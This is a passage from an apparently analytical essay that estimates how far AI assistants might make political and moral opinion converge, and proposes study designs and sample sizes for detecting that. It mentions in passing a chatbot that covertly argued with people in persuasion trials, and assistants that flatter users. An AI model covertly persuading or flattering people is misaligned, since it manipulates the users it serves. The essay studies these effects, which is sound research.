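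Among those who did watch, DellaVigna and Kaplan's persuasion rates run from 3 to 28%. If half the viewers already agreed with the channel, this is a gain of 1.5 to 14 points, or 0.04 to 0.36 SD. That is close to the range in the middle rows of the table, but it is so wide that the broadcasting studies do little to narrow the estimate. Much of the width comes from uncertainty about the size of the audience. For example, *Blameocracy* (2025), which estimates how political rhetoric affects donations, reports a persuasion rate of 0.94% if everyone in the average county could have received the message, and about 9.45% if only a tenth could have. Fox also moved viewers toward one party, which need not reduce disagreement.

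Martin and Yurukoglu's model gives a more direct estimate of convergence. In it, watching a channel for an hour a week moves people about 5% of the way toward the channel's position in a year. If assistants are as persuasive per minute as cable news, three minutes of political conversation a week would move people only about 0.2% of the way toward the assistant's position in a year. Over five years the shift would be just over 1%, and the standard deviation of opinion would fall by the same percentage if everyone got the same answers.

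If each minute with an assistant were instead ten times as persuasive as a minute of cable news, the standard deviation of political opinion would fall by about 11% in five years. Ten times is a generous assumption, because conversations in the trials were at most about one and a half times as persuasive as fixed messages. This estimate also assumes that none of the shift in opinion fades. If half of the accumulated shift faded each year, the fall would level off at somewhere between about 0.5% and 4.5%.

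### Single policies and deeper values

These calculations support different ranges for opinions about a particular policy and for values such as whether divorce is acceptable.

| | Single policy | Deeper values |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the SD after five years | From a slight rise to a fall of 5% | From no change to a fall of 6% |
| Change after 25 years | About the same | A fall of up to 25% |
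| Basis for the largest fall | The covert chatbot, with half its influence fading every eight weeks | Ten times cable news's influence per minute, with no fading |
| What could make the range too low | Influence that lasts longer | Moral advice hidden in other conversations |

For a single policy, the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range. A 5% fall would require an ordinary assistant to influence people as strongly as one covertly arguing with them. Few conversations concern any one policy, and parties and newspapers will keep arguing about it. A rise is possible if assistants mostly flatter people or help them find better arguments for their own side.

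The range for deeper values rests on weaker evidence. It comes from applying Martin and Yurukoglu's model to the 1.9% of conversations about relationships and personal reflection, which would be a little over a minute a week for the average user. If assistants had the same influence per minute as cable news, the SD would fall by about 0.6% in five years and 3% in 25. With ten times that influence, it would fall by about 6% and 25%. But the model describes voting, and values may be much harder to change. In Tanzania, Pangani FM campaigned for gender equality for more than two years without changing general attitudes toward it.

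The 25-year figure is worth taking seriously because some early influences seem to last. Italians who watched Mediaset as children still voted differently decades later. Young people also use assistants more than older people do. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 17% of the youngest group got news from chatbots each week, compared with 5% of the oldest. If assistants affect values while people are still forming them, the influence might not fade the way the effect of an argument about a tax does. No study of children who grew up with assistants has run long enough to find out.

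Both ranges also assume that everyone uses an assistant and gets the same answers. The effect on differences between countries would be smaller. Suppose two countries' average views on divorce are 20 points apart, and five years of use move each user's views 6% of the way toward the assistant's answers. If everyone used an assistant and got the same answers, the gap would narrow by 1.2 points. If the answers in the two countries differed by 10 points, in the same direction as the views, it would narrow by 0.6 points. If, in addition, only a third of the people in each country used an assistant, it would narrow by 0.2 points.

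## Research designs that could detect the effect early

Most surveys would fail to detect the gap between countries narrowing by 0.2 points in five years, or even by 1.2 points. Effects this small are also easy to confuse with differences that existed before anyone used an assistant, so a study needs a good comparison group as well as a large sample.

### Why users and non-users differ anyway

The simplest study would ask people whether they use AI and compare the opinions of users and non-users. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), provides evidence that this comparison would mislead, because AI use differs by party. In a Gallup panel of American workers, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026.

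In a workforce with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans who use AI at these rates, Democrats would make up 54.6% of frequent users and 48.2% of everyone else, even if AI had never changed anyone's mind. That 6.4-point gap is several times the effect of using a covertly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks, which was about 1 point.

Adjusting for people's characteristics helps, but the result depends on which ones the researcher includes. In data from 2024 and 2025, Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats were 4.8 points more likely than Republicans to use AI frequently. The gap shrank to 0.8 points once they accounted for education. When they also accounted for occupation, industry and other characteristics, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use it. A study of opinion could reach a wrong conclusion because of the characteristics it includes or leaves out, and it would also need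 to adjust for some that few surveys record, such as curiosity or trust in technology.

The same problem affects the spread of opinion. Graduates use AI at work more than other people. If graduates also agree with one another more than the population as a whole does, users' opinions will have a smaller standard deviation than non-users', even if AI has no influence.

### Where a fair comparison could come from

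A better design needs something other than people's own choices to determine who uses an assistant, or what the assistant tells them.

| Source of variation | Outcome to measure | Main threat | Earliest useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch dates that differ by country | Opinion in repeated surveys | Few countries to compare, and other assistants are already available | Now, if existing surveys cover the right months |
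| A national ban | Writing and search habits | People get round the ban | Within weeks |
| Free subscriptions, by lottery or age limit | Opinions and values | Free versions already exist | After about a year |
| Random offers of access, or payment to abstain | Average and spread of opinion | Dropout, and use of other assistants | Six months for policies, longer for values |
| A sudden change in one assistant's slant | Movement toward the new position | Users leave | Within a few months |
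| An outage | Likeness of posts and petitions | Users switch to a rival | Within days |
| Better performance in one language | Opinion among its speakers | Bilingual people already use another language | About a year after the improvement |

### Launches, bans and free subscriptions

Google launched AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, at different times in different countries. It introduced them in eight EU countries and Switzerland in March 2025, according to Euronews' *Google’s AI feature on hold in most EU member states* (2025). France got them on 22 July 2026, together with a conversational search tool called AI Mode (Sortiraparis' *Google Overview lands in France* (2026)). *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) already uses the delay between the American and European launches to study visits to Wikipedia. Researchers could use the launch dates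 to study opinion in the same way.

The comparison is more credible because the reported reasons for the French delay have no obvious connection with how French views on divorce or immigration were changing. The technology site Thurrott quotes a Google executive who blamed regulatory uncertainty, and the trade site PPC Land links the delay to disputes over publishers' copyright. Belgium had AI Mode from October 2025, with support for French, so researchers could compare French speakers on either side of the border over the following nine months. But people in France could use ChatGPT throughout, so the study would measure only the added effect of AI search.

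Bans on AI assistants are a less promising way to detect the effect. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access about four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. Italian developers affiliated with an organization became about half as likely to release new software in the first two working days of the ban, but soon recovered. Broader measures of their output did not clearly change.

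Searches for virtual private networks also rose in Italy, as did use of Tor; both tools can get around blocks. People who care most about an assistant are probably the most likely to get around a ban, so a ban mainly removes light users. Four weeks is also very little time for opinions to change, especially when ChatGPT was only a few months old.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that the Maltese government would offer a free year of ChatGPT Plus to people who complete an AI course. By early November, about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Those who finished first were probably keener on AI than those who dropped out or had yet to start, so comparing the two groups would bring back the selection problem. If the government drew lots to decide which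 new applicants could start first, the programme would become a randomized trial.

Malaysia has offered free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 (The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026)). Researchers could compare 30-year-olds with 31-year-olds, who are just over the age limit but should otherwise be very similar. But 100,000 subscriptions cover only a small share of young Malaysians, so most 30-year-olds would not have one and the average difference between the two groups would be tiny. A lottery among applicants would again be much better.

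School programmes could show whether assistants affect people's values while those values are forming. OpenAI is working with the governments of Estonia and Greece on education. If a ministry randomly chose some schools to get an assistant a year before the others, researchers could follow both groups of pupils into adulthood and compare their views. Pupils in the other schools could still use assistants on their phones, which would make any difference between the groups smaller.

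### Random access for a year

A trial could offer access to people who don't yet use an assistant, or pay current users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the second approach with 625 American ChatGPT users. They randomly assigned people to give up AI for either 14 days or, in the comparison group, one day, and used software that blocked more than 30 assistants. Because both groups had agreed to abstain, they should be less likely to drop out at different rates.

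The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became about 0.10 SD less lonely relative to the comparison group, and they met more people in person. In 7.7% of written responses about their social lives, they mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. The trial did not measure political or moral opinion, but this finding is relevant to it because someone who asks a sister about a marriage instead of ChatGPT may hear a view much more particular to their family.

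Zhao and colleagues also found that loneliness fell more among people who had had ChatGPT accounts longer, while daily time spent using it made no difference. Two weeks without AI may therefore reveal habits that took years to develop, which is a reason to include long-time users in a trial of opinion. But two weeks is too short to show whether their values would change.

Existing trials are mostly brief. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 28-day trial with 981 people. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial with 600 to 900 people in three groups. One group would get ordinary access to an assistant, another would get an assistant that presents several perspectives, and the third would get no access from the researchers. Comparing the first two groups is particularly useful because both would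 have an assistant, so the comparison would test whether the assistant's behaviour matters.

Paying people to avoid AI for a year would be expensive. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who would accept $40 a week to abstain. At that rate, a year costs $2,080 per person, or about $28 million for the 13,600 abstainers a trial would need to detect a shift as small as the one the covert chatbot produced. It would probably be cheaper to let everyone keep an assistant and randomly vary which one they use, or whether it stores information from past conversations.

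### When an assistant changes its slant

Researchers could study a sudden change in slant the way *Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) studied Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. The study used a long-running panel in which 8,362 Americans answered questions before and after the purchase. It combined 145 questions about political and social issues and compared how views changed among daily Twitter users and other people.

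Daily Twitter users moved 0.036 to 0.057 SD to the right relative to everyone else, and the difference persisted for up to two years after Musk bought Twitter. They moved on race, economic fairness and the war in Ukraine, but not on climate, where Musk is less conservative. This makes Twitter itself a more likely cause than a general shift to the right.

Serlin and Yorgason classified people by how often they had used Twitter in May 2021. This matters because the most liberal users were the most likely to leave after Musk took over. If they had instead compared 2021 users with 2024 users, users would have seemed to move right simply because liberals had left.

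They also checked whether the shift among daily users had begun before the purchase, and found no clear sign that it had. People who used other social networks but not Twitter every day showed no comparable shift. These checks rule out the most obvious alternative explanations, though something else could still have affected Twitter users in particular.

The average shift hides some division. Republicans on Twitter became more favourable to their own party, while strong Democrats moved slightly the other way.

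The same design could measure an assistant's pull directly. Suppose a company changes its assistant so that its answer to some question moves from 70 to 50, and its users' average opinion then falls by 1 point relative to that of people who use other assistants. The pull is the users' 1-point shift divided by the assistant's 20-point shift, or 0.05. If the SD of opinion is 20, a shift of 1 point is 0.05 SD, and detecting it would take about 6,300 people in each group.

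The change in slant has to be large and last for months. The rise in GPT-5's refusals about abortion in September 2025 lasted only about a week, which is probably too short to affect anyone's opinion. Researchers also need to know who used which assistant before the change, so they should start asking survey panel members now.

### Outages and languages

ChatGPT outages could show how much assistants affect what people write, although an outage lasts only hours and is unlikely to change what they believe. If petitions or forum posts became less alike whenever ChatGPT went down, and more alike when it returned, that would be good evidence that the assistant caused the similarity. Researchers could use topics and countries where few people rely on ChatGPT as a comparison.

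Differences in how well an assistant works across languages could reveal slower effects. Suppose a country has two official languages, and a new model greatly improves an assistant in only one of them. Researchers could compare how opinion changes among speakers of each language before and after the improvement. The timing would depend mainly on the developer's data and priorities, not on local politics.

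But the improvement might change the assistant's slant as well as its quality. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which models showed a stronger pro-government bias when prompted in the languages of countries with less press freedom. If speakers of one language began to use the assistant more and also received different answers, researchers would need a record of those answers to determine what had influenced the speakers.

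### What researchers need to record now

Researchers can wait until next year to survey people, but they have to collect an assistant's answers now to know what it would have told those people today. Metaxa and Engler want models' answers on a wide range of topics checked daily or weekly, because a single audit cannot show when the answers changed.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a project that has begun part of this work. The project asks models to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and records how often they refuse. In 2025 it covered GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, which it tested in both English and Chinese. It repeated the tests every two weeks, because one round took about ten days, and checked OpenAI's separate content filter every week.

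Models refused between 1.2 and 3.9% of requests. Dai and colleagues detected changes that companies had not announced. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat text about Israel rose substantially. But refusals are not always political. In the first round, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason for 103 of its 166 refusals.

AI Watchman also can't track an assistant's position. A model could switch from opposing rent control to supporting it and repeat the same Wikipedia page both times. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) is closer to what a study of opinion needs, because it recorded 12 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days, which lets researchers see how the content changed.

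A permanent record would be large because a model's answers vary at random. Metaxa and Engler estimate that researchers need to repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. Asking five assistants 400 questions in ten languages, 20 times each, would produce 400,000 answers. Doing this every week would produce about 21 million a year. Testing how the assistants respond to users with different histories would multiply that number.

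The record also has to cover the products people use, including their memory features and default settings, and not just the underlying models. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits.

Surveys need to run alongside this record and ask large samples the same questions each time. They should use a scale with many points so that they can measure spread as well as averages. With a yes-or-no question, the spread of answers can fall just because the average moves.

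### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually choose a sample that gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two equal groups whose opinions follow a bell curve, the approximate formulas are:

people per group to detect a shift in the average = 15.7 ÷ shift²

people per group to detect a fall in the SD = 7.8 ÷ fall²

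The shift is in standard deviations and the fall is a proportion, so a fall of 1% is 0.01. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| Effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Average shifts by 0.034 SD, as with the covert chatbot | 13,600 |
| SD falls by 5%, the largest estimate for a single policy | 3,100 |
| SD falls by 1% | 78,000 |
| SD falls by 0.6%, the five-year estimate for deeper values at cable news's influence per minute | 217,000 |

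By this standard, the proposed six-month trial is far too small. With 200 to 300 people in each group, the smallest average shift it could reliably detect is about 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations, seven or eight times the covert chatbot's effect.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is even less promising. Suppose a tenth of Italians used it, and losing it for four weeks undid half of an effect as large as the one the covert chatbot had over eight weeks. Average opinion would shift by 0.0017 SD, and a survey would need more than five million people in each country to detect it.

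Interviewing the same people before and after reduces the sample size needed. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.8, a study needs about 4,900 people per group instead of 13,600 to detect the shift in the average. It still needs about 46,000 per group to detect a 1% fall in the SD. Earlier answers help less with the SD because they predict people's later opinions better than they predict how far those opinions are from the average.

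Asking many questions also helps, because people's answers to any single question contain a lot of noise. Serlin and Yorgason's 145 questions gave them a standard error of 0.013 SD, so they had about a 74% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 SD. Noise is a particular problem for measuring spread. If noise accounts for 30% of the variance in people's answers, a 1% fall in the true SD appears as a fall of only 0.7%, and the required sample roughly doubles.

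Studies that randomly offer people an AI assistant need larger samples if some people don't take up the offer. If the offer raises use by only 50 percentage points, the average effect halves, and the required sample rises from 13,600 to about 54,000 people per group.

### Why whole regions need larger samples

Assigning an assistant by region requires even more people. People in the same region share news, employers and politicians, so their opinions may move together for reasons unrelated to AI. Interviewing another thousand people in a region gives a better estimate of its average opinion, but not of what that average would have been without the assistant.

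Comparing one region that gets an assistant with one that doesn't could not reliably detect an effect the size of the covert chatbot's, about 0.7 points. Suppose opinion has an SD of 20 points, and each region's average typically drifts by 0.9 points between surveys, independently of the others. The two regions' changes would then typically differ by about 1.3 points by chance alone. To detect the effect, a study would need at least 28 regions with the assistant and 28 without it, even with unlimited interviews. With 1,000 people interviewed in each region before the launch and another 1,000 after it, the study would need about 55 regions and 110,000 interviews per group.

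National events are a serious problem for the comparison between France and Belgium. Dividing France into many regions doesn't help much if a presidential campaign moves opinion in all of them at once. A cooperating AI company could instead launch a feature in randomly chosen towns within each country.

### Earlier signals

People's arguments may become more alike before their positions do. Researchers could ask a random sample each year to explain their views on rent control or assisted dying, then count how many arguments appear only once, as Kim, Chang and colleagues did with essays. Letters to newspapers from before ChatGPT would provide a baseline for written arguments. Spoken answers would be better than written ones, which assistants could have drafted. If spoken arguments also became more alike, people would probably have absorbed some of what they read.

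Another signal would be survey answers that move toward the positions assistants take. Suppose the public averages 40 on one question and 80 on another, while the leading assistants are at 70 and 50. With a pull of 0.05, meaning that opinion closes 5% of the gap, the averages should move to 41.5 and 78.5. A country that was becoming more liberal would be unlikely to show this pattern across hundreds of questions if assistants were to the left of the public on some and to the right on others. The evidence would be stronger if opinion moved most on questions that people often ask assistants about.

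This test requires the weekly record because researchers need to know how assistants answered before public opinion moved. Without it, they couldn't rule out that assistants had changed their answers to match the public. People might also paste an online questionnaire into an assistant and submit its answers, which would create the same pattern without changing anyone's opinion. At least some of the interviews should therefore take place in person.

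### Results that would count against each view

If assistants make opinion converge, people who get similar answers from one should become more alike than people who don't use one. A year-long randomized trial with 78,000 people per group could test this. If the standard deviation of opinion did not fall, and the estimate was precise enough to exclude a fall of 1%, convergence within a country would be very unlikely to matter over a few years. A trial with 3,100 people per group could only cast doubt on a fall of about 5%. The strongest evidence against convergence between countries would be national averages that didn't move toward a shared assistant position, even where use was high.

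A randomized trial could test the prediction that AI assistants divide opinion. One group would use an assistant that remembers its users, and the other would use the same assistant without memory. If sycophancy and tailoring divide people, opinions should spread out more in the group with memory, or the gap between political parties should grow more there. If a large trial found neither effect, that would be strong evidence against division between individuals. Division between countries would seem less likely if, after accounting for other causes, opinion in China and the United States moved closer together on questions where the two countries' assistants differ more than their publics do.

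The view that little will change is the easiest to refute, because one large and lasting effect would be enough. For example, after a sudden change in an assistant's slant, its users' opinions might shift in the same direction and stay there for a year. Finding no effect in a few hundred people over a month would be only weak evidence for this view, since a trial of that size would probably miss even an effect large enough to matter.
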